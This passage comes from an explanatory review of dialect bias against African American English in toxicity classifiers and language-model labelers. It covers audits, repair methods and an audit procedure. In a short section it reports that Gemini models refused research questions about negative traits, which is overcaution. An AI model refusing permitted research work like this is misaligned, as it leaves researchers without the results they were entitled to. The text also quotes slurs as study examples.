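Rewording often changed a tweet's label from "hateful" to "abusive", so the two labels are best counted together. Their combined total fell from 96% to 57% for the Founta 2018 classifier and from 99% to 66% for the Davidson 2017 classifier. Swearwords clearly have a large effect on how these classifiers label tweets.

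It is more surprising that the classifiers still marked so many of the reworded tweets as toxic. In 50 tweets that the team checked by hand, the substitution had removed every swearword and kept the meaning 78% of the time. But failed substitutions can't explain most of the toxic marks that remained. Even if the other 22% all still contained swearwords and the Davidson 2017 classifier marked them offensive at the original rate, it must have marked about 55% of the tweets without swearwords offensive.

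One of the team's examples is "Nah you my n\*gga bruh". Replacing the n-word with "man" leaves a friendly sentence with nothing rude in it, yet one classifier still labelled it offensive and the other labelled it abusive. This is what we would expect if the classifiers had learned to associate toxicity with the words that tend to surround swearwords in AAE.

Harris and colleagues examined grammar by listing AAE words and phrases in four categories and comparing the tweets that contained them with the full set.

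| Tweets | Number | Offensive (Davidson 2017) | Abusive (Founta 2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AAE tweets | 50,000 | 28.5% | 19.9% |
| Auxiliary verbs, such as "finna" | 4,169 | 28.3% | 20.7% |
| Aspectual markers, such as "he be" | 1,211 | 27.9% | 21.5% |
| Preverbal markers, such as "ain't" | 1,893 | 28.7% | 21.7% |
| Word order and negation, such as "don't never" | 138 | 25.4% | 20.3% |

The rates barely differ, and Harris and colleagues concluded that these four kinds of grammar have little effect. The design can't support a much broader conclusion, because every tweet in the comparison already had a very high AAE score. The test therefore compared AAE containing certain phrases with other AAE. If a classifier penalised the dialect as a whole, the rates in all five rows would be equally high, and the comparison would not reveal the penalty. The list also included forms such as "gonna"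 and "wanna", which people use in many kinds of English.

Harris and colleagues recommended comparing AAE grammar directly with its mainstream equivalent. In Törnberg's matched-pair test, most of the language models penalised the AAE versions, so grammar and spelling seem to matter, at least for those models.

The swearword test has a similar gap, because the team didn't reword any white-aligned tweets. Removing swearwords from those tweets would presumably lower their scores as well. The experiment shows that swearing raises the scores of AAE tweets, but not how much of the difference between dialects it explains.

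Because some tweets had been deleted, Harris and colleagues could recover only about half of the Founta 2018 dataset. Just 9% of the recovered tweets were labelled abusive, compared with 27% of the original, so abusive tweets had evidently disappeared at a higher rate than the rest. The two teams therefore trained their classifiers on quite different mixtures of tweets, even though both papers give the dataset the same name.

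### Audits since 2025

In 2025, Ghimire still found the bias in toxic-bert, an older open classifier trained on online comments from a Jigsaw competition. Across 10,000 tweets in each dialect, the model's average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for white-aligned English. For "identity hate", the averages were 0.046 and 0.005. At every cutoff between the extremes, the model would flag more of the AAE tweets.

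Ghimire called this a difference in false positive rates, which assumes that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, though he admitted that some probably weren't. His averages also hide how uneven the scores were. Half the AAE tweets scored below about 0.05, so most AAE passed without trouble and a minority with high scores pulled the average up.

The evidence on commercial services is less direct. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw during 2024. They found that the services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech, and flagged too many reclaimed slurs and too many harmless posts about Black people.

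This audit sorted posts by the group they were about, not the dialect they were written in. A post about Black people can be in standard English, and a complaint about homework in AAE doesn't mention any group. The results make a bias against AAE plausible in these services but don't measure it.

Perspective's false positive rate also depends heavily on the test posts. It wrongly flagged 3.3% of the harmless posts in a collection of long news comments, and 42.3% of those in a collection of short posts with explicit language. Anyone quoting a false positive rate for Perspective would therefore have to say which posts it refers to.

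Researchers won't be able to test Perspective after it closes at the end of 2026. According to the Perspective API notice, Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests after February. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw never disclosed the model's version or date, so repeating the 2018 test before the shutdown couldn't show which model update had caused any change.

Platforms are replacing such tools with large language models. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general models and four moderation systems on 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs. They compared each system's verdict, reclaimed or derogatory, with the majority view of raters from the group the slur targets. All the systems did worst on the n-word. On those posts, nearly all had a negative kappa, meaning they agreed with the raters less than expected by chance, and the highest kappa was only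 0.04, for Llama 3.

One moderation system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs. Its designers built it to screen requests to chatbots, so tweets are an unfair test of its quality, but the result is a good reason not to use it on social media.

The comparison also put the other systems at a disadvantage. The raters were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, but the basic prompt gave the models only a definition of the task. The raters also disagreed a lot about the n-word, which limits how well any system could match their majority. The general models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are well behind the current ones. The study is strong evidence that switching to a language model doesn't solve the problem by itself, but it provides only weak evidence about the best models available now.

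The central 2019 measurement was the false positive rate for each dialect on tweets with human labels. No audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated it for a system that platforms now use. The newer studies measure average scores, or how systems respond to particular slurs or to posts about particular groups.

### How to run an audit

A platform could fill that gap for its own classifier with a few weeks' work.

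1. Record the classifier's version, the date, the cutoff score and what happens to posts above the cutoff. The cutoff can matter more than the model. On one dataset of implicit hate speech in the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective ranked a hateful post above a harmless one 83% of the time, but missed 75% of the hateful posts because they scored below the cutoff.

2. Draw posts at random, not by keyword, from the platform where the classifier will run. Take only a few per author, so that a handful of busy accounts can't decide the result.

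3. Have AAE speakers confirm which posts are in AAE and say which are harmless, without seeing the classifier's scores. People familiar with the other posts should answer the same question about those. Using the training labels instead would mean checking the classifier against the mistakes it learned from.

4. For each dialect, calculate the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags and the share of toxic posts that it misses. About 430 harmless posts per dialect are normally enough to detect a difference between 5% and 10%. Toxic posts are rare in a random sample, so the second figure will need extra posts, for instance from user reports. Without it, a classifier that flags nothing would look perfectly fair.

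5. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling authors rather than posts, because posts by one person tend to resemble each other. Davidson and colleagues made 100,000 draws per group in their keyword comparisons, although each group had only about 20,000 to 25,000 tweets with "n\*gga". They therefore counted each tweet four or five times, which made the differences look about twice as certain as they were.

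6. Look for the cause with matched pairs. If the classifier wrongly flags 30 of 200 harmless AAE posts and 12 of their 200 mainstream versions, the dialect adds 9 percentage points.

The results of the fourth and sixth steps may disagree, and the audit should report both. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current language models on hateful and harmless sentences about seven groups. The models seemed to flag harmless sentences about some groups more often than others. Most of the difference vanished when the sentences were identical except for the group's name. That part had come from reclaimed slurs, which the test suite included for only some of the groups.

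Such a result doesn't show that the classifier treats everyone equally, because a classifier that flags every use of "n\*gga" still affects AAE speakers most. This effect shows up in the rates from the random sample but not in matched pairs without the word.

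## Repairing the labels or replacing the raters with a language model

A team whose audit finds too many flags on harmless AAE posts could pay AAE speakers to relabel the training data. Researchers have mostly looked for cheaper repairs, which change either how the classifier learns or the labels it learns from. The most successful repairs removed between an eighth and a quarter of the false positives on AAE with the Founta 2018 dataset, but the one repair described here for the Davidson 2017 dataset removed none. Teams can now also have a language model label the posts instead of human raters, but most of the language models tested so far also rate AAE as more toxic.

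### Hiding the dialect from the classifier

In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov tried to stop a classifier from using dialect as evidence of toxicity. In their program, an encoder turns each tweet into a list of numbers. A classifier uses those numbers to predict the toxicity label, and a second predictor, the adversary, uses them to predict whether the tweet is in AAE.

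The encoder and classifier first learn in the ordinary way, so the numbers come to contain anything that helps to predict the raters' labels, including signs of dialect. After that, training alternates. The adversary spends two passes through the data learning to recognise AAE from the numbers. The encoder and classifier then spend two passes reducing

α × (error on the toxicity label) + (1 − α) × (penalty when the adversary's output differs from 0.5)

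An output of 0.5 means that the adversary rates a tweet as equally likely to be in AAE or not. If the penalty is cross-entropy, as is usual, it is 0.69 at an output of 0.5 and 1.20 at an output of 0.9. The encoder can lower the penalty only by removing the information that moves the adversary's output away from 0.5. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov set α to 0.05, which puts 95% of the weight on hiding the dialect, and repeated the cycle ten times.

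They had no tweets with human labels for both toxicity and dialect, so they took the dialect labels from the detector by Blodgett and colleagues. They tested the resulting classifier on AAE tweets from each labelled dataset, and on 20,000 tweets from Blodgett and colleagues' AAE corpus, which they assumed were all harmless. The table shows how often the classifier wrongly marked AAE tweets as offensive or abusive.

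| Training data | Test tweets | Ordinary training | With adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta 2018 | AAE tweets in the same dataset | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Founta 2018 | 20,000 from the AAE corpus | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| Davidson 2017 | AAE tweets in the same dataset | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| Davidson 2017 | 20,000 from the AAE corpus | 23.7% | 24.3% |

With the Founta 2018 dataset, adding the adversary led the classifier to flag about 430 fewer of the 20,000 tweets, but it still flagged nearly 2,900. Its accuracy on the labelled test set fell from 81.2% to 80.3%.

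Xia and colleagues report false positive rates only for AAE. If the new classifier also flagged fewer tweets in other dialects, the gap between dialects may not have narrowed.

The repair failed on the Davidson 2017 dataset. Xia and colleagues point out that raters had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in the test set toxic, leaving only 49 on which the classifier could improve. That sample is too small for the rise from 38.3% to 42.6% to mean much, but its size doesn't explain why there was no improvement on the 20,000 other tweets. The training data are a more likely cause. If nearly every AAE tweet has a toxic label, the classifier sees very little harmless AAE, and removing the signs of dialect also removes much of what predicts the label.

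The method also couldn't hide the dialect completely. The adversary's accuracy at recognising AAE fell by about 6 to 10 percentage points on one dataset and 2 to 5 on the other. Training beyond six to eight passes sharply reduced the classifier's accuracy at detecting toxicity.

Adversarial training, which hides the dialect from the classifier, is roughly the opposite of dialect priming, which tells raters the dialect so that they can read "his ass" as "him". The classifier then has to treat "ass" the same way in every variety of English. This can help with a tweet such as one about being "dirty as hell bruh" and needing "dat shower", which the ordinary classifier marked as abusive and the adversarially trained one did not. It is less likely to help with "I saw his ass yesterday", where the word is harmless because of the dialect.

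### Filtering and relabelling the training data

Zhou and colleagues changed the training data instead, using the Founta 2018 dataset. They first tried filtering, which removes tweets that might teach the classifier a shortcut. One way to do this is to train a first classifier on all the tweets and record how easily it learns each label. The easy tweets are often those in which a single swearword predicts the label. The most successful filter kept the tweets whose labels were hardest to learn, so the final classifier had fewer chances to learn to treat any swearword as toxic. But labels can also be hard to learn because they are wrong, and this filter can keep those too.

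*Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media* (2020) has a similar aim but keeps all the tweets. It gives them different weights in training, to weaken the link between particular phrases and a label.

Zhou and colleagues' other repair was to correct the labels, on the assumption that a harmless tweet stays harmless when translated into mainstream English. They used the language model GPT-3 to translate AAE tweets that raters had labelled toxic, then ran a classifier on the translations. If the classifier judged a translation harmless, they relabelled the original tweet as harmless.

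The relabelling changed 954 of 8,260 toxic labels on AAE tweets, or 12%. Zhou and colleagues checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% of them. At that rate, about 150 of the 954 new labels are wrong, though with a sample of 50 the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 250.

| Training data | False positive rate on AAE |
|---|---|
| Original | 16.8% |
| Best filter | 13.7% |
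| Relabelled AAE tweets | 12.7% |

Changing fewer than a thousand labels did slightly more than the best filter, but it lowered the classifier's F1 score from 92.3 to 91.6.

The relabelling has a weakness: the classifier that scores the translations was trained on the skewed labels. The method will relabel "I saw his ass yesterday" as non-toxic if GPT-3 translates it as "I saw him yesterday", but probably not if GPT-3 keeps the swearword. If GPT-3 softens a real insult, the method could also label the insult non-toxic. The method only removes toxic labels, so it can't find abuse that raters missed. Zhou and colleagues offered it as a demonstration and warned against using it in practice.

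The result is still encouraging for human relabelling. Crude automatic corrections to 12% of the toxic AAE labels removed a quarter of the false positives, so relabelling by AAE speakers who read all 8,260 tweets would probably remove more. Reading each tweet once, at 30 seconds a tweet, would take about 69 hours.

### When a better classifier gets a worse score

Both teams measured accuracy against the original labels, which penalises a classifier for disagreeing with the raters' mistakes. For example, if raters labelled 500 hostile AAE tweets and 200 of 500 harmless ones as toxic, a classifier that judged all 1,000 correctly would score 80% accuracy.

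| Tweets | Number | Flagged before repair | Flagged after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, labelled toxic | 500 | 480 | 470 |
| Harmless, labelled toxic | 200 | 180 | 80 |
| Harmless, labelled harmless | 300 | 60 | 45 |

The same flags give very different scores depending on what counts as correct:

| Measure | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, by the raters' labels | 90.0% | 80.5% |
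| Accuracy, by what the writers meant | 74.0% | 84.5% |
| False positive rate, by the raters' labels | 20% | 15% |
| False positive rate, by what the writers meant | 48% | 25% |

The repair lowers accuracy by 9.5 points and the false positive rate by only 5 points when measured against the raters' labels. Measured against what the tweets' writers meant, it raises accuracy by 10.5 points and lowers the false positive rate by 23 points. The results differ because the repaired classifier no longer flags 100 harmless tweets that the raters had labelled toxic, and each one counts as a new error against their labels.

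The small losses that Xia and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues reported could be of this kind, or the repaired classifiers could really be missing more abuse. The published scores don't show which, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that biased test labels make such scores unreliable.

A team that can't afford to relabel its training data should at least have AAE speakers relabel part of the test set. Otherwise it may reject a useful repair because the test score fell, or accept one that only reproduces the original raters' labels more closely. The team also has to choose a standard for what makes a label correct. The example above assumes that the standard is what the writer meant.

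### Language models in place of raters

A team can ask a language model a question about a post, such as whether it is toxic, and store the answer as the label. This is cheap and doesn't require training the model on existing labels for the task. Törnberg tested whether the labels depend on dialect, using 19 models from nine organisations between January and March 2026. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick.

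The toxicity question covered 20 messages, each in an AAE and a mainstream version. The models received batches of ten drawn at random from both sets, without dialect labels. Eighteen of the 19 models marked the AAE versions toxic more often than the mainstream versions, and the average gap was 9.1 percentage points.

That gap amounts to just under two extra toxic labels for the AAE versions in a set of 20 messages. Each model gave as many as 500 answers about toxicity, but most were repeat judgements of the same 40 texts, usually at a setting that makes a model choose its most likely answer every time. The repetitions therefore add little information, and one or two unusual messages could account for much of the gap.

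The agreement among 18 of the 19 models is also weaker evidence than it appears. Eight of the models came from OpenAI, and all 19 judged the same messages, so any flaw in a message could affect them all in the same direction. Törnberg doesn't report how many of the individual toxicity gaps were statistically significant. For anger, where the average gap was larger, nine of the individual gaps were significant.

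Gemini 2.0 Flash completed only 75% of the dialect experiment, and Törnberg attributes the shortfall in the Gemini models to refusals on questions about negative traits. The experiment had 16 questions, so the missing quarter is equivalent to all the answers to four questions. If the refusals were concentrated in questions like the one about toxicity, the Gemini models' gaps are based on far fewer answers than the other models' gaps.

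All 20 messages express confrontation or frustration, so the experiment doesn't test whether models mark a friendly AAE post as toxic. No people rated the messages, so the gap could mean that the models judged the AAE versions too harshly or the mainstream versions too leniently. Either would be a bias, but they need different corrections.

Törnberg made the AAE versions by applying nine features from a list, and does not report having AAE speakers check the results. Text with too many of these features could sound odd and draw a harsher label for that reason. But *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research suggesting that artificial AAE underestimates the effects of the real dialect. The true gap could therefore be larger or smaller than nine points.

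Despite these limits, the experiment is good evidence that replacing raters with a language model doesn't remove the problem, and that switching to a different model probably won't either. Taking a majority vote among several models wouldn't help much if nearly all of them are biased in the same direction.

### Why grammar matters here

Törnberg's result seems to conflict with the finding by Harris and colleagues that grammar had little effect on classifiers trained on the two Twitter datasets. The studies' different designs explain most of this conflict. Harris and colleagues compared AAE tweets only with other AAE tweets, while Törnberg compared AAE with mainstream English and could change several features in one message.

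The systems also learn from different text. A classifier trained on tweets full of swearwords can get most of its labels right by looking for those words. A language model is trained on far more text of every type, including text in which people treat nonstandard grammar as a sign of ignorance or aggression. Törnberg found much larger gaps on questions about status, with models on average 77 percentage points less likely to say that an AAE text had a professional tone. Some associations this strong could easily affect a model's answers about toxicity.

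*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested how six open models handle individual features of AAE. The researchers split real AAE tweets in two and measured whether each model gave the second half a higher probability in AAE or in mainstream English. The models generally favoured mainstream English even after an AAE opening, most strongly for negative concord, as in "ain't nobody". In the test by Harris and colleagues, the category with negative concord had the lowest rate of "offensive" marks. But favouring a mainstream continuation is not the same as calling a sentence toxic, so the six-model result is only a hint about which grammar to test first.

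The same study also had the models label the sentiment of each tweet and its mainstream translation as positive, negative or neutral. Depending on the model, the two labels differed for 15% to 53% of the pairs. Some differences must come from translations that changed the tone. To reduce this problem, the researchers also had the models label the versions translated back into AAE, and calculated

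Pr(AAE label = mainstream label | AAE label = back-translated label)

The researchers left out tweets whose label changed after translation into mainstream English and back, and tweets that AAE speakers had not judged natural after back-translation. For the model Gemma 3, the share of matching labels was 84.9% before these exclusions and 86.6% after, a change within the margin of error. Poor translation therefore doesn't appear to explain most of that model's inconsistency. The same calculation would work for toxicity labels.

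### Language models compared with AAE speakers

Törnberg's experiment has matched texts but no human judgements. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* has no matched texts, but AAE speakers alone decided its reference labels for 406 tweets with many AAE features. The study is about emotions, but anger is close enough to toxicity for its results to be a warning.

GPT-4o-mini wrongly detected anger 2.8 times as often in the AAE tweets as in the others, and disgust 2.9 times as often. It also missed joy four times as often in AAE. SpanEmo, an older emotion classifier, had a false positive rate for anger of 60% on the AAE tweets and 25% on the others.

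The AAE speakers marked more anger than the outsiders did, which should have reduced the number of false positives. The gap is therefore unlikely to come from unusually lenient reference labels. The four stronger systems also tended to agree more with the outsiders' labels than with the AAE speakers' labels, except on love.

However, the tweets differed in more than dialect. The features that the researchers used to identify AAE included the n-word and "ass" constructions, so the AAE tweets contained more words that a model might mistake for anger. The reference labels are also limited, because two AAE speakers labelled 76% of the AAE tweets and only one labelled the rest.

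The study tested a possible remedy, Latimer, a version of GPT further trained on material such as folk tales, oral histories and community publications. Its ratio for anger was 2.6, compared with 2.8 for GPT-4o-mini. An improvement that small could be due to chance, and Latimer scored slightly worse on the emotions overall.

### Telling a language model the dialect

Dialect priming changed human raters' answers, and it would be far easier to try on a language model because it only requires adding a sentence to the prompt. No published study appears to have done this for toxicity labels and AAE, though several experiments have given models related information.

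Dorn and colleagues tested five language models on posts containing reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs and compared their answers with those of gender-queer raters. Some prompts stated whether the post's author belonged to the group that the slur targets, and others also asked the model to reason step by step about what this implied. Neither kind of prompt helped much. The models did worst on posts whose wording suggested that a group member had written them, where their F1 was at most 0.24.

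The score of 0.24 looks worse than it is, because F1 tends to be low when harmful posts are rare. Still, it is no better than one might get without reading the posts. The raters judged 15.5% of posts by group members to be harmful, and at that rate, flagging every post would give an F1 of 0.27.

*Personas with Attitudes* (2024) instead prompted a model to rate posts as an invented person, sometimes described as Black and sometimes as conservative. Describing the rater as Black seemed to lead the model to treat the n-word as reclaimed, judging by the AAE posts whose ratings differed most between the two descriptions. The Black personas also rated some anti-Black posts as more toxic than the conservative personas did, so the description didn't simply make the model more lenient.

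These posts were the most extreme cases. Such a persona also may not resemble real raters. In the studies by Sap and colleagues, Black and white people gave AAE posts similar ratings. A model whose ratings change sharply when the persona is described as "Black" may be reproducing a stereotype of how Black people answer.

Worked examples are another way to supply missing knowledge. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, some prompts contained three labelled tweets, chosen from those that people who don't speak AAE had misunderstood, and others added explanations written by AAE speakers. Across all the tweets tested, F1 changed by about a percentage point at most, and the explanations made it slightly worse. A benefit limited to AAE could be partly hidden in that overall score.

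The quality of the examples may also be to blame, since a model can't learn much about AAE from an example that contradicts itself. According to the explanation in one example, a tweet expresses anger and not sadness, but the answer below it lists sadness and leaves out anger.

Priming might also change a model's answers without improving its understanding. Törnberg found that all 19 models rated people with Black-sounding names as slightly more hireable than people with white-sounding names, but rated writers of AAE as much less hireable than writers of mainstream English. He suggests that developers may have trained models to avoid visible discrimination based on names without changing how they respond to dialect. If so, writing "this post is in African American English" in the prompt might trigger the same trained behaviour and lower every toxicity score, including those for real abuse.

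A test would need harmless and hostile AAE posts, each with a mainstream version, and prompts with and without the sentence about dialect. An invented result shows what to look for:

| Posts | Marked toxic without the sentence | Marked toxic with it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless AAE | 25% | 12% |
| Harmless mainstream versions | 10% | 10% |
| Hostile AAE | 90% | 70% |
| Hostile mainstream versions | 88% | 87% |

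On harmless posts, the sentence naming the dialect cuts the gap between dialects from 15 points to 2. But the model now misses 30% of hostile AAE posts instead of 10%, so people who receive abuse in AAE are less well protected. Testing a separate prompt with a note about "-ass" and reclaimed slurs would show whether naming the dialect helps more than explaining the words, which the human experiment did not settle.

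### Checking a model before it labels a dataset

The usual check on a language model's labels is to compare a small sample with human labels. Törnberg warns that this is unlikely to reveal the bias. Suppose that 10% of the posts are in AAE and the model wrongly marks an extra 9% of them as toxic. This adds less than one percentage point to its overall error rate, or about two mistakes in a sample of 200 posts. If the human raters misread AAE in the same way, even those two would count as correct.

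The sample should therefore contain several hundred AAE posts labelled by people who speak the dialect. Suitable data are scarce. The 406 tweets in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* have emotion labels, and AAE speakers have judged 2,000 of the paired tweets in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* for meaning, sentiment and naturalness, but not for toxicity.

Adding toxicity labels to those 2,000 tweets would be the cheapest way to fill the gap. If three speakers each spent 30 seconds on every tweet, the work would take about 50 hours in total and cost $1,125 at the $22.50 an hour that Deas and colleagues paid. The pairs already exist, so a team could then test whether a model's labels match AAE speakers' judgements and whether those labels change when only the dialect does.
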